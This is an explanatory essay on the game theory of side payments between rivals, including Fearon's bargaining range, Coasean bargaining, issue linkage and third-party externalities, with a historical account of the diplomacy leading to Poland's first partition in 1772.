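# Paying for a deal between rivals with a weaker party's assets

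## Why rivals who want a settlement may lack the means to pay for it

A side payment is something of value that one party to a bargain gives another to win its agreement on a separate matter. A firm may pay a competitor to drop a lawsuit, and a government may offer a trade concession to get its way in a fishing dispute. Usually the payer gives up something of its own, but strong powers have often settled a quarrel by letting one of them take land, revenue or legal claims from a weaker state. Such a transfer is an outside payment, meaning a side payment made with the assets of a weaker third party that has no effective veto over the deal. The partition of Poland in 1772 is the best-known case.

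Greed explains some of these bargains, since land that its owner cannot defend is easy to take. Need may explain others. Two rivals may both prefer a settlement to a fight and still fail to reach one because neither can spare anything the other would accept in exchange. They can then use a neighbour's province as payment. If rivals take from third parties because they lack money, then rivals with plenty of it should have less reason to do so, whether they are states or AI systems that hold funds and computing power. If they do it because it is easy, money makes much less difference.

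### The bargaining range

The theory starts from a puzzle that Fearon (1995) set out in *Rationalist explanations for war*. Wars keep happening even though both governments know beforehand that fighting will be costly. So there ought to be some settlement that gives each of them what it could expect from the war plus a share of the costs they both avoid. Familiar explanations, such as the absence of a world government or the hope of gain, show why a ruler might find war attractive, but not why two rulers cannot find a settlement that both prefer.

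In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute a territory, and A ends up with a share x, between 0 and 1. If they fight, A wins the whole territory with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. War costs A cA and B cB, measured in the same units as the territory. Fearon meant these costs to be relative to the stakes, so cA is large when there is little to win, even if A expects few casualties.

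Fighting is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Each of these is a war value, meaning what a party expects to get from fighting, after costs. A party accepts no settlement worth less than its war value. So A takes any x above p − cA. B keeps 1 − x, and accepts as long as 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which comes to the same thing as x being less than p + cB. Every division in the interval

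(p − cA, p + cB)

leaves both states better off than war. This is the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both rivals prefer to fighting. Its width is cA + cB, so it exists whenever war costs anything at all, however lopsided the military odds.

In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Such a split may not exist if the players disagree about the odds. If each is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both that much.

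Such disagreement leads to the first of Fearon's two main explanations for war between rational governments: each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and each gains by misrepresenting it. The second is that governments cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain that one of them will later want to break. He also allowed a third, that the stake may be impossible to divide, which he found logically sound but less convincing. The model assumes that x can take any value between 0 and 1. If the stake is a throne that one of two princes must occupy, x can only be 0 or 1, and neither value lies in a range that runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

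### What money and linked issues would do

Fearon doubted that indivisible stakes cause many wars. Most disputes have several parts, and where they do not, he wrote, payments of money or goods, or links to other issues, "should have the effect of making any issues in dispute perfectly divisible". For example, one side can take a whole province and pay the other for it. Since the payment can be any size, they can divide the province's value in almost any proportion without dividing the land.

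Issue linkage works in a similar way. States settle two or more disputes in one bargain, so that a gain on one makes up for a loss on another. For example, one state gives way on a river and the other on a tariff. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, noted that most of the well-publicised linkages of their day looked like attempts by countries strong in one field to use their bargaining power in another. They added a more benign rationale, drawn from the economics of exchange, in which linking issues lets countries complete more agreements that benefit both. But linkage is still a kind of barter, so each state must want something that the other can concede, at the same time and on roughly the same scale.

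Money removes the need for each rival to hold something the other wants, because it is fungible, meaning exchangeable unit for unit and useful for many purposes. It can also serve as a common currency, a good that all the bargainers value and can count, so they can net gains and losses against each other. In Coasean bargaining, named after the economist Ronald Coase, parties with clear rights, low transaction costs and the means to pay reach the outcome worth most to them jointly. Baliga and Sjöström (2013) applied this idea to armed conflict in *Bargaining and War*, a survey of formal models. Because war destroys resources, some other outcome is worth more to the parties jointly, and rational parties who can bargain freely and pay each other without restriction should never choose war.

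The result has conditions, and who can pay for a settlement depends on them. One is that the parties have the same information. Another is transferable utility, which means that value can pass from one party to another at a fixed rate, as money roughly allows. *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, by Kaneko and Wooders, defines a player's utility from an outcome x together with a gain or loss of money ξ as u(x) + ξ. The value of the outcome to the player, u(x), does not depend on how rich the player is, and each unit of money adds one unit of utility. When a unit of money changes hands, the giver's utility therefore falls by one and the receiver's rises by one. Only the money moves, and the formula involves no judgement that the receiver deserves it more or feels it more keenly.

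Kaneko and Wooders distinguish transferable utility, which describes the players' tastes, from whether the rules of the game allow side payments. Voters might value money in the way transferable utility requires and still live under a law that forbids them to buy each other's votes.

Kaneko and Wooders assume that every player has enough money that its budget limit, the most it can hand over from what it owns, never matters. They defend this as reasonable when payments are small relative to the players' incomes, but warn that some solutions in the theory may call for transfers larger than the players' "hidden" budgets allow. The limit matters a great deal for a state whose treasury was emptied by the last war. Baliga and Sjöström show in a formal model that two fully informed states can end up fighting when one of them can pay only out of its current output and the prize is a long-lived asset.

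A ruler may be unable to pay for a settlement for several reasons. The treasury may be empty, or it may hold money in a form or amount that means little to a rival who wants fortresses and taxpayers. Even if the rival would accept the money, custom or opinion at home may rule out buying or selling the thing in dispute. Baliga and Sjöström mention a possible taboo on handing over land in peacetime. A payment from a third party's assets avoids all these obstacles, provided that the third party owns something the rival wants.

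### Land as payment, and what diplomats meant by compensation

Land once served much of the purpose that money serves in the theory. Fearon recalled that princes often bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia in the nineteenth century, and as late as 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, though the war began that year anyway. Leaders of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries could not trade territory as easily as their predecessors, which Fearon attributed partly to the domestic consequences of nationalism. He compared the Congress of Vienna, which redrew the map of Europe in 1814 and 1815, with the negotiations after the First World War.

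Fearon concluded that when rivals fail to create an intermediate settlement, the cause is usually domestic politics or something like it, not the nature of what they are disputing. That seems right, but he did not discuss at this point the possibility that rivals could settle by using a third party's land. Nationalism makes it politically difficult for rulers to give up their own provinces, but it adds much less difficulty, or none, to giving up a province whose inhabitants have no voice in either rival's politics. The rise of nationalism that Fearon described should therefore make concessions of a ruler's own land rarer without discouraging concessions of a third party's land as much.

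Diplomats called territorial payments compensation, meaning a gain granted to one power to offset its own loss or another power's gain. *Foundations of compensation theory in international relations* (Janković and Pellicciari, 2025) describes it as a regular feature of European dynastic and international politics before the second half of the nineteenth century, often in the form of an exchange of territories or other sources of income. The practice continued into the twentieth century. During the First World War, Russia wanted Bulgaria to join its side, so it asked Serbia to give up parts of Macedonia to Bulgaria. In return, Russia promised Serbia none of its own land, but Serb-inhabited lands that still belonged to Austria-Hungary. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union kept the Polish territory it had occupied in 1939 and compensated Poland with land from defeated Germany.

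Janković and Pellicciari want a broader definition. They treat compensation as any mechanism by which international actors, state or non-state, balance or increase their power relative to others. In their account, it occurs when an actor loses territory, falls behind in territorial reach or loses political influence, or when several actors cooperate or resort to unconventional measures to make up for their weaknesses. This definition covers both Iran's support for Hezbollah and France's sale of frigates to Greece in 2021, after Australia had cancelled a large submarine contract with France. Its breadth may suit their purpose of explaining proxy wars, but it is less helpful for understanding bargains between rivals, since nearly any recovery from a setback counts as compensation, even if nobody granted anything.

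Even in the narrow sense, compensation differs slightly from a side payment. A side payment only has to give the recipient more than it would expect to get from war. Compensation in the old diplomatic sense is a gain that a power asks for to offset what its neighbour is getting. A ruler who reasons this way may hold out for far more land than it would take to make peace better than war, and a third party then gives up the extra land.

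### A worked example

In a simple example, two rivals, R and A, both want a province that they cannot divide. (This A is not the state in Fearon's formula.) R values the province at 100 and A values it at 60. If they fight, each wins with probability 0.5 and bears a cost of 20. R's war value is therefore (0.5 × 100) − 20 = 30, and A's is (0.5 × 60) − 20 = 10. A third state, T, owns nearby land that it values at 40, and a war between R and A would not affect that land.

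Suppose first that neither rival has anything to pay with. If R gets the province, A gets nothing, so it fights, because war is worth 10 to it. If A gets the province, R fights, because war is worth 30 to it. There is a war in either case, and R and A together expect 40 from it, whereas peacefully awarding the province to R would have been worth 100.

An obvious objection is that they could toss a coin for the province. An even chance of winning it is worth 50 to R and 30 to A, against 30 and 10 from fighting, and the toss is free. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) makes this objection to Fearon in general form, arguing that war is a costly lottery and that there is always a free lottery with the same odds that both sides prefer, even when the prize is indivisible. For Powell, the obstacle is that the parties cannot commit themselves to the result. In the example, the loser of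 the toss gets 0 but can still go to war, for an expected 10 if it is A or 30 if it is R, so it has a strong reason to break the agreement.

If R has some money, it can take the province and pay A 12. R ends with 88 and A with 12, each more than its war value, and they settle. Any payment between 10 and 70 would work, so R needs only slightly more than 10. A could instead take the province and pay R between 30 and 50, which would also beat war for both. But the province is worth 40 more to R than to A, and as long as R has enough money, it can always make A a better offer. Coasean bargaining would therefore give R the province.

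Powell's difficulty remains, since A could take the 12 and attack anyway, but A now has a payment to lose. If R pays in instalments and stops as soon as A breaks the peace, A keeps its word because the 12 exceeds its war value of 10. R keeps paying because a war would bring it down to 30.

Suppose finally that R has no money and instead offers to let A seize T's land. The land is worth 15 to A and seizing it costs 2, so A gains 13. Because this is more than 10, A lets R have the province. R ends with 100, A with 13 and T with 0. As before, the deal holds only if A would forfeit the payment by attacking, so R must be able to drive A off T's land. That is harder than stopping an instalment, so a buyer who pays in land runs a greater risk that the seller will try to take more.

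| Outcome | R | A | T | Total | Total if T's land is worth 80 to T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and A fight over the province | 30 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| R takes the province and pays A 12 | 88 | 12 | 40 | 140 | 180 |
| R takes the province, A takes T's land | 100 | 13 | 0 | 113 | 113 |

The totals depend on the assumption that all three parties measure value in the same money. They show how much the three could share if that money could move freely among them. A unit lost by T may still matter more or less than a unit gained by A.

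If T's land is worth 40 to T, the three parties' combined total is 113 with the outside payment and 80 with war. This is the best case for such bargains, since the rivals avoid a war and the total is higher even after counting T's loss. It is still 27 less than the total under the cash deal. A gets nearly the same amount either way, 12 in cash or 13 in land after the cost of taking it, but R gives up only 12 to provide the cash, while T loses 40 when A takes the land. An outside payment is an inefficient way to move value whenever the owner values the asset more than the taker does, and owners usually do, if only because they live there.

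If the land is worth 80 to T instead of 40, war leaves the three with 120 in total, more than the 113 they would have with the outside payment. The outside payment always yields 113, while war yields 40 plus whatever the land is worth to T, so the settlement is worse than war whenever the land is worth more than 73 to T. A war that also damaged T would raise this threshold. Wars between a country's neighbours often do damage it, so 73 is low for a realistic case.

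None of this alters the rivals' choice, because R compares 100 with 30, A compares 13 with 10, and neither comparison includes T's valuation of the land. They would strike the same deal even if the land were worth 800 to the people who live on it. It is also unclear whether R would behave better with a full treasury, since R ends with 100 when T pays and 88 when R pays. T can affect the outcome only if it has enough resources of its own to offer A more than 13 to stay away.

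## What the theory of side payments proves, and what it leaves out

In the worked example, R got the province through Coasean bargaining because R valued it more and could pay A to stand aside. The idea comes from Ronald Coase's 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost*, about people whose activities harm one another and who can buy and sell the right to do the harm. If they can bargain freely and with full information, they reach the same outcome whoever held the right at the start. In 1982 the political scientist Robert Keohane used this idea to explain why states build international institutions, which make bargaining easier and reduce uncertainty. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, reply that he overlooked a further condition, that the parties must be able to pay each other.

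They illustrate it with a trade dispute. In 2008 the World Trade Organization ruled that American cotton subsidies had unfairly hurt Brazilian exports. The United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year and went on subsidising its cotton farmers.

### How payments separate the policy from the balance of power

Their model has two states, a challenger C and a defender D, who bargain over a policy x. D wants x to be high and C wants it to be zero. C makes one offer, consisting of a policy and a payment t from D to C, and D can only accept or reject it. (The paper calls the payment T, which is the third state in the worked example.) A negative t means that C pays D. If D accepts, the payoffs are

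C: t − c(x)  D: v(x) − t

where v(x) is the policy's value to D and c(x) is its cost to C. Each extra unit of x adds less to v than the last one did and more to c. If D rejects the offer, C gets wC and D gets wD. These are their outside options, which in a dispute that could end in fighting are their war values.

Suppose that x runs from 0 to 10, that v(x) = 20x − x² and c(x) = x², and that C would get −40 if the talks failed. (These numbers do not come from the paper.) C wants the lowest policy that D will accept, so without payments it offers the x at which v(x) = wD. A stronger D gets a higher x.

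With payments, C does better by choosing the policy that creates the most value for the pair and then charging D for it. As long as another unit of x is worth more to D than it costs C, both can gain if C concedes the unit and D pays for it. They stop where v′(x) = c′(x), when the last unit is worth to D what it costs C. In the example, 20 − 2x = 2x, so x is 5. C then sets the payment at v(5) − wD, which leaves D with what it would have got by refusing.

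| D's outside option | Policy without payments | C and D's total | Policy with payments | Payment | C and D's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2 | 32 | 5 | D pays C 39 | 50 |
| 64 | 4 | 48 | 5 | D pays C 11 | 50 |
| 84 | 6 | 48 | 5 | C pays D 9 | 50 |

D's strength sets the policy when nobody can pay, but when payments are possible the policy is 5 in every row, and D's strength determines only the size and direction of the payment. Who makes the offer doesn't affect the policy either. If the two states have equal proposal power and D's outside option is 36, the expected payment falls from 39 to 12 and x stays at 5.

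Realists see international politics as a contest for power and expect strong states to shape institutions to suit themselves. Kennard and colleagues use this result to argue that this view is misguided wherever states can pay each other. But how well each state does still depends on its power, since D gets exactly its outside option in every row of the table. The result holds only if the states can pay any amount and know each other's outside options.

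### When payments make failure more likely

Usually C does not know exactly how well D would do without an agreement, so it has to choose between a generous offer that D will probably accept and a tougher one that D may turn down. Kennard and colleagues show that being able to pay can make agreement less likely, although many scholars assume it makes agreement more likely.

In the example, suppose C knows only that D's outside option lies between 0 and 80, with every value equally likely. With payments, C's best offer is x = 5 in return for a payment of 30 from D. This leaves D with 45, so D accepts if its outside option is worth less than that, which happens 56% of the time. Without payments, C's best offer is a policy of about 3.4. This leaves D with about 56, and D accepts 70% of the time. C does better on average when it can demand money, but the two sides reach a deal less often.

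C makes a less generous offer with payments because it has to give up more to make D better off. At a policy of 3.4, C can make D better off by one unit while losing only about half a unit itself, because D values the extra policy more than C minds giving it up. With payments, the policy is already at the efficient level, and C loses a full unit for each unit D gains. In the paper's general condition, payments raise the chance of agreement only if they increase the value to C of an agreement with the marginal defender by enough to outweigh this larger loss.

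If C is instead unsure how much D values the policy, it can offer D two packages, a high policy at a high price and a lower policy at a lower price, and learn from D's choice which kind of defender it faces. C has to make the cheaper package unattractive to a defender who cares a great deal about the policy, so it sets that package's policy below the efficient level. If C loses too much by doing this, it offers only the expensive package, and a defender who cares less about the policy refuses to deal.

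In *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager (2011) finds that adding an issue can reveal information even if nobody pays anything. In his model, states can't convey information through talk alone when they discuss one issue. When they discuss two or more, they can sometimes communicate which matters more to them.

### What happens when the budget limit binds

In the paper's two-period version, the balance of power can change. D's outside option will rise by Δ in the second period, so D will then demand better terms. C may prefer to fight now, while it is still relatively strong. D can try to prevent this by paying C more in the first period, but only up to its budget limit, b.

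The appendix to *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics* gives the thresholds at which the outcome changes. The outcomes below are for a case where D's outside option is now 36, C's is still −40, D can pay at most 69, and the future counts four times as much as the present (a discount factor δ of 0.8).

| Rise in D's outside option | Outcome in the first period |
|---|---|
| Up to 27.5 | Same policy and payment as without the rise |
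| 27.5 to 35 | Policy stays at 5 and D pays C more |
| 35 to 41.25 | D pays its limit of 69 and also accepts a lower, inefficient policy |
| Above 41.25 | C fights |

Raising D's budget limit by one unit raises the last two thresholds by (1 − δ)/δ, which is 0.25 here. If D could pay 89 instead of 69, those thresholds would be 40 and 46.25, and a rise of 42 in D's outside option would no longer lead to war.

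D could get the extra 20 by letting C take a neighbour's province that is worth 20 to C. On this reading, an outside payment is a way of raising b. This is an inference from the model, since Kennard and colleagues do not discuss assets that belong to third parties. Land also differs from the payments in their model in at least one important way. Those payments leave both states' outside options unchanged, whereas a province can make C stronger in a later war.

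An outside payment might also succeed where no amount of the rivals' own money could. The appendix considers an issue that the states can settle only at one extreme or the other. Payments between them prevent failure if at least one extreme is worth more to the pair than failure. The worked example meets this condition, since giving R the province is worth 100 to the pair and war is worth 40. The illustration does not meet it if x has to be 0 or 10 and D's outside option is 64. Both extremes then give the pair a total of 0, while failure gives them 64 − 40 = 24. The states would gain from x = 5, but they cannot choose it, and paying each other does not raise their total. If C could also take a neighbour's land that it values at 30, settling would be worth 30 to the pair, and they could divide that so that both preferred settling to failure.

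Even a state with a full treasury may find payments expensive. Davis, in *War as a Redistributive Problem*, notes that the Kennard model does not consider payments that are possible but costly. His own model covers transfers between groups within a country, where some value is lost as a government moves it, through economic losses from taxation or through political embarrassment. If a fifth of the money is lost in the worked example, R's taxpayers have to give up 12.5 for A to receive 10, but they give up nothing when A takes T's land. R's government may therefore prefer to pay with T's land even though it could afford to pay in cash.

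### Linkage as a substitute for payments

States that cannot pay each other in money may be able to trade concessions. Suppose one agreement would give X a gain of 10 and Y a loss of 4, and another would give X a loss of 3 and Y a gain of 8. Each state blocks the agreement that would hurt it. If they accept both as a package, X gains 7 and Y gains 4. Tollison and Willett described mutually beneficial linkages of this kind, and Vaaßen, in a later literature review, explains that they help by removing distributional barriers between the negotiating parties.

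The second agreement works like a payment from X to Y, except that X cannot adjust its size. In *Multi-Issue Bargaining and Linked Agendas*, Horstmann, Markusen and Robles (2001) analyse such trades using "comparative interest", a concept modelled on Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. They show that a country can benefit from adding an issue to the agenda even if it would gain nothing from that issue on its own.

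Whether linkage helps states reach agreement is hard to test, because treaty collections usually contain only the negotiations that succeeded. For *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) collected data on European alliance negotiations that failed between 1860 and 1945 and combined them with an existing database of alliance treaties. He then used matching to compare negotiations that included an offer to link the alliance to trade with similar negotiations that did not. He found that these offers substantially increased the probability of agreement. In his University of Michigan dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, he estimated the increase at 36 percentage points for the same years.

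That is a large effect, but matching can only account for differences the researcher has recorded. Governments that already expected to agree may have been more willing to talk about trade, in which case the estimate is too high. Poast also studied states negotiating an alliance, which may have had more to offer each other than two rivals on the brink of war. So his findings are good evidence that adding an economic issue helps states conclude alliances, but weaker evidence that it would have stopped rivals from fighting.

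### The losses that the theorem does not count

Coase's result is about the people who take part in the bargain. When C and D choose x = 5, they maximise their own combined payoff, but someone outside the negotiation may lose. Suppose each unit of x reduces an outsider's payoff by 12. At x = 5, C and D gain 50 between them and the outsider loses 60, so the three together are worse off than if x were zero. Their combined payoff is highest when v′(x) = c′(x) + 12, which gives x = 2.

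If D's outside option were 36, C and D would choose x = 2 without payments and x = 5 with them. Moving from 2 to 5, they gain 18 and the outsider loses another 36. Better bargaining between two parties can therefore make things worse overall. The cotton agreement may be an example, since it compensated Brazil but not other countries whose farmers compete with subsidised American cotton. In the *Washington Post* in 2014, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc criticised a later payment to Brazil, partly because he thought it was bad for poor countries.

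*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) analyses a related problem in which one party, the principal, offers contracts to several others, and each contract may affect people who did not sign it. For example, a monopolist might pay customers to promise not to buy from any competitor. Each customer who signs makes a competitor less likely to enter the market, which hurts the other customers. Refusing to sign becomes less valuable as more customers sign, so the monopolist can pay the remaining customers less to sign.

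In Segal's model, the principal's profit equals the total surplus minus what the others could get by refusing. The principal therefore has a reason to make refusal worse, even if this reduces the total. If what each party gets by refusing doesn't depend on what the others do, this incentive disappears and publicly announced contracts are efficient. If instead each contract harms those who refuse, the principal tends to make too many contracts.

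The people who refuse in Segal's model have received an offer, whereas T in the worked example has not. Segal mentions such outsiders in a footnote, such as consumers when firms merge to form a monopoly, and writes that his notion of efficiency "does not have a normative appeal" in those situations. The bargain between R and A is likewise efficient for them in the sense that they have no better deal available, but this is no reason to think it is a good outcome.

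### What changes if T can make an offer

Suppose T can join the negotiation and has money. R has offered to let A take T's land, which would give A 13 after the cost of seizing it. T values the land at 40, so it can offer A 14 to let R have the province and leave T alone. R still gets 100, A gets 14, and T is left with 26 after the payment. The total is 140, as it was when R paid A in cash.

If T can bargain, A takes the land only if it is worth more to A, after the cost of seizing it, than to T. Coase's theorem offers the owner of an asset only this limited protection. Any payment from T to A of 13 to 40 would leave both at least as well off as if A took the land, so A could demand almost 40. The total would still be 140, but T would be hardly better off than if it had lost the land. Segal finds something similar when the principal can make each person's contract depend on how the others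 respond. The principal then proposes the efficient outcome and threatens anyone who refuses with the harshest available punishment.

T could try to bribe R instead, but R gets 100 from the settlement and only 30 from war. T would have to pay R more than 70 to reject the settlement, and T's land is worth only 40. A is much cheaper to bribe. T could pay A 14 to make peace, but A gets 10 from fighting R, so T can instead pay it only 4 to reject R's offer and fight.

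| Outcome | R | A | T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes T's land and R takes the province | 100 | 13 | 0 | 113 |
| T pays A 14 and R takes the province | 100 | 14 | 26 | 140 |
| T pays A 4 to fight R | 30 | 14 | 36 | 80 |

A gets 14 either way, and T is better off by 10 if R and A fight. R would lose 70 and would outbid T, but it has no money, which is why it offered T's land. So bringing T into the negotiations restores the total to 140 only under some further condition. For example, T would prefer to pay for peace if the war would cause it more than 10 in damage. In the worked example, the war causes T no damage.

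T often cannot make either offer, because it may not be invited to the negotiations or may not learn of them until R and A have agreed. *Contractual Chains*, a theoretical paper on networks of contracts, examines cases where people affect one another but only some pairs can communicate and sign contracts. If R and A are such a pair and T is linked to neither, T cannot pay to avoid a bad deal, however much it values its land.

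T may also lack money. Its land is worth 40 to T because people live and work there, and T may have no way to turn that into 14 in cash. It could give A part of the land instead, but A values all of it at only 15. If the land's value is spread evenly, T would have to give up 14/15 of it to provide A with 14, losing more than 37 of its 40.

Even if T has the money and a place in the negotiations, A might take the payment and then seize the land anyway. T can pay in instalments and stop if A breaks its word, as R could in the cash settlement, but each remaining instalment has to be worth enough to keep A from taking land worth 13. T has no army that could drive A out afterwards, so it has to rely on R, who already has the province and may not want to risk a war for T's sake.

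### Why a third bidder can unsettle every deal

T's offers to A are an example of a more general problem. When two parties bargain, the worst either can do is walk away, but when there are three, any two can make a deal that leaves out the third. In 1981 the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen described a case in which this makes every agreement unstable, even if bargaining costs nothing.

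*The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, Coase's reply to Aivazian and Callen, sets out the figures from their example of a laundry harmed by pollution from two factories. Operating separately, the smaller factory earns $3,000, the larger one $8,000 and the laundry $24,000, for a total of $35,000. The two factories can earn $15,000 together by agreement, the smaller factory and the laundry $31,000, and the larger factory and the laundry $36,000. Total earnings are highest if both factories close, because the laundry would then earn $40,000 and could pay them for closing.

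Suppose the three firms agree to a deal that gives the smaller factory $4,750, the larger factory $9,750 and the laundry $25,500. The larger factory and the laundry now have $35,250 between them, but could have $36,000 if they left the agreement and dealt only with each other. If they do, the smaller factory is back to $3,000 and can win over one of them with a better offer. The firm left without a partner can then do the same.

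No other division of the $40,000 would solve this. The three pairs can earn $15,000, $31,000 and $36,000, which add up to $82,000. Each firm belongs to two of the pairs, so giving every pair at least what it can earn by itself would take half of that, $41,000, which is $1,000 more than the firms have. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no group can improve on by itself the core, and in this case the core is empty.

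Coase accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion that the firms would go on making new contracts forever. He calculated that if they did, and the partners in each new contract split the gain equally, the smaller factory would average about $4,333 over time, the larger factory $9,333 and the laundry $25,333. All three would know that they would be better off with the original agreement.

Coase's main answer was that real contracts last for some time and include penalties. Each factory could promise to pay the laundry $10,000 per period if that factory reopened. The laundry could promise $20,000 per period to whichever factory it left out of a later deal. No firm would then gain by breaking the agreement. Coase also thought economists should not spend too long on imaginary worlds without transaction costs, and compared studying them in detail to divination from a goose's entrails.

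His answer works for firms because a court can make them pay. If R, A and T signed such a contract, nobody could make A pay a penalty unless R or some other power was willing to use force. Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) makes a similar argument about politics within countries. Those who hold political power could often do better by promising to use it well in exchange for payment. But they cannot bind themselves to keep the promise, because their power lets them break it and nobody stands above them to enforce it.

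Kapstein (2025), in *Side Payments in World Politics*, raises this problem for payments between states, which he thinks need "binding agreements" to be effective. States discount one another's promises because no one can enforce them, according to *When do side payments between countries generate positive results*, a summary of his research by Princeton SPIA, where he teaches. Rich countries, for example, have given poorer ones billions of dollars less in climate finance than they promised. Kapstein found that both sides are more likely to keep to an agreement when the payment imposes little economic or political burden. He also expects side payments to be small, because he thinks of them as a continuing flow that a country may need as constant inducement to stay in an agreement.

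If he is right, rivals with a great deal at stake may be unable to settle with money, even if they are rich, because the payee would not trust the payer to keep paying. Land has an advantage because once A occupies T's territory, A no longer depends on any promise from R. But as the worked example showed, land is also harder for R to take back if A attacks.

Some evidence suggests that weak states can make agreements that protect them. Poast's dissertation also examined buffer states, which lie between two rivals that have recently been at war. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, calls them a hard case because they are so prone to invasion that other states are reluctant to stay committed to them. The dissertation found that buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were less likely to be invaded or occupied than those with other alliances, and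 that their allies violated the terms less often. Unlike a single payment, a trade agreement gives an ally something to lose every year if it abandons the buffer state. However, a state that can obtain such an agreement may be safer to begin with, and a state whose neighbours want only its land has little to offer in return.

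## Poland, 1772: land in place of a war over the Ottoman provinces

The bargain that led to the first partition of Poland began with a dispute over Ottoman land. In 1769 and 1770 Russian armies conquered Moldavia and Wallachia, two Ottoman principalities north of the Danube. Austria threatened war if Russia, Prussia's ally, kept them. By August 1772 Russia had given up its claim to the principalities, and all three powers had agreed to take Polish land.

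### The quarrel over the Principalities

The war that brought Russian armies to the Danube started in Poland. Russia treated Poland as a protectorate, and in 1767 and 1768 it forced the Sejm, the Polish parliament, to accept a Russian guarantee of the country's political system. Nobles who opposed this formed an armed league, the Confederation of Bar, and later in 1768 the Ottomans declared war on Russia. In September 1769 the Russians routed the Ottoman army at Khotin, on the Dniester, and took control of Moldavia. By the end of 1770 they also held Wallachia. Sorel, in *The Eastern Question in the Eighteenth Century*, follows the diplomacy of these years through the letters of rulers and their ministers.

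Austria bordered both Principalities and did not want a much stronger neighbour there. In July 1771 its chancellor, Wenzel Anton Kaunitz, warned Russia and Prussia that Austria would fight if Russian troops crossed the Danube.

Frederick II of Prussia had been Russia's ally since 1764 and was paying it subsidies during the war. He feared that the alliance could drag him into a war between Austria and Russia over conquests that did him no good, and that the two could dictate to Prussia if they came to terms without him. He therefore needed a settlement that satisfied both Austria and Russia and included Prussia.

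### Offers from 1768 to 1770

In December 1768, before the fighting had properly begun, Kaunitz proposed a way for Austria to recover Silesia, the rich province that Frederick had seized from it in the 1740s. Frederick would return most of Silesia and take Courland, a duchy under Polish overlordship, and the greater part of Polish Prussia, which separated his eastern lands from the rest of his kingdom. The Ottomans would pay 20 million piastres to ease the exchange. Kaunitz admitted to Empress Maria Theresa and her son, Emperor Joseph II, that the idea might look ridiculous. Maria Theresa rejected it because she doubted that Frederick would ever give up Silesia.

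Frederick's own proposal followed in February 1769. He did not want responsibility for it, so he attributed it to a retired diplomat, Count Lynar, and told Victor Solms, his envoy in St Petersburg, to mention it if he saw fit. Under the plan, all three powers would gain at Poland's expense. Austria would get the city of Lemberg (now Lviv) and Zips, a district on the Hungarian border, in return for helping Russia against the Ottomans. Prussia would get Polish Prussia, the neighbouring bishopric of Warmia and a protectorate over the port of Danzig. Russia would take whatever part of Poland it liked, to cover the cost of the war.

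Nikita Panin, who ran Russian foreign policy, was not interested. He replied that the three powers ought to ally to drive the Ottomans out of Europe, where Austria could find compensation for Silesia. He did not object to Prussia taking Polish Prussia, but he thought Russia already had more land than it could govern. Frederick disliked this plan because he wanted the Ottoman Empire to survive as a possible distraction for Austria or Russia in a future war. He dropped the Lynar scheme for the time being.

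The French minister Choiseul wanted to separate Prussia from Russia, and in March 1769 he hinted that Frederick could have Warmia and Courland if he changed sides. Some accounts credit France with also proposing that Austria recover part of Silesia, but in the correspondence that Sorel reproduces, Kaunitz makes that proposal. Frederick listened to the French only to get better terms from Russia. That August Choiseul suggested to the Austrian ambassador that Austria might take the better part of Poland, although France was supposed to be Poland's friend.

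Austria had already begun taking land from Poland. In February 1769 it occupied Zips, which a Hungarian king had pledged to Poland in 1412, and in 1770 it moved its line of troops further into Polish territory.

### Prince Henry's visit and Frederick's letters

In June 1770 Prince Henry wrote to his brother Frederick that he would like to see him master of the Baltic coast. Frederick teased Henry about his appetite and answered that Prussia was too weak, and that neither Austria nor Russia was eager to help it grow. *Correspondence Preceding the First Partition of Poland*, from German History in Documents and Images, includes this exchange and the letters Frederick sent to Solms in February 1771.

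By then Henry had spent the winter in St Petersburg. On the evening of 8 January 1771, Catherine II joked to him about the districts Austria had occupied and asked why everyone should not take something too. Her courtier Count Chernyshev suggested Warmia. Henry thought they meant it.

Frederick said Warmia was not worth six sous, but Polish Prussia tempted him. Even without Danzig, it would give him the Vistula and a land link to East Prussia, and he told Henry it would be worth a large sum of money. He also refused to keep working for Russia's peace terms for nothing. He wrote that if he did, his reward would be the one the Cyclops Polyphemus promised Odysseus, to be eaten last.

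Frederick made his formal proposal in a letter to Solms on 20 February 1771. Austria had surrounded several Polish towns and up to 97 villages and was already governing them as its own, so he argued that nobody could keep Poland intact. He wanted to prevent Austria from gaining land while Prussia gained none. He would look for old claims in his archives and occupy "some little province", which he could hand back if Austria withdrew. He thought that only the Poles had a right to complain, that their behaviour had forfeited any claim to consideration, and that they could not obstruct peace once the great powers agreed.

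A week later he turned to Russia's share, writing that "it must be indifferent to Russia in which quarter she gets the compensation" for its war. In the English translation, the next sentence says that Russia need not look only to Poland, which seems to suggest compensation elsewhere. But Sorel reports that in his letters of these weeks Frederick asked that Russia give up the left bank of the Danube and take its compensation in Poland. In return, the Poles could have a piece of the Ottoman provinces of Moldavia and Wallachia.

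His claim of indifference assumes that a province in one place is as good as a province of the same size in another. Panin disagreed. Russia already dominated the whole of Poland, so annexing part of it was worth less than gaining the same amount of new land, and partition meant letting two neighbours into a country that Russia had controlled alone. Catherine found the offer more attractive than Panin did, and her council supported her.

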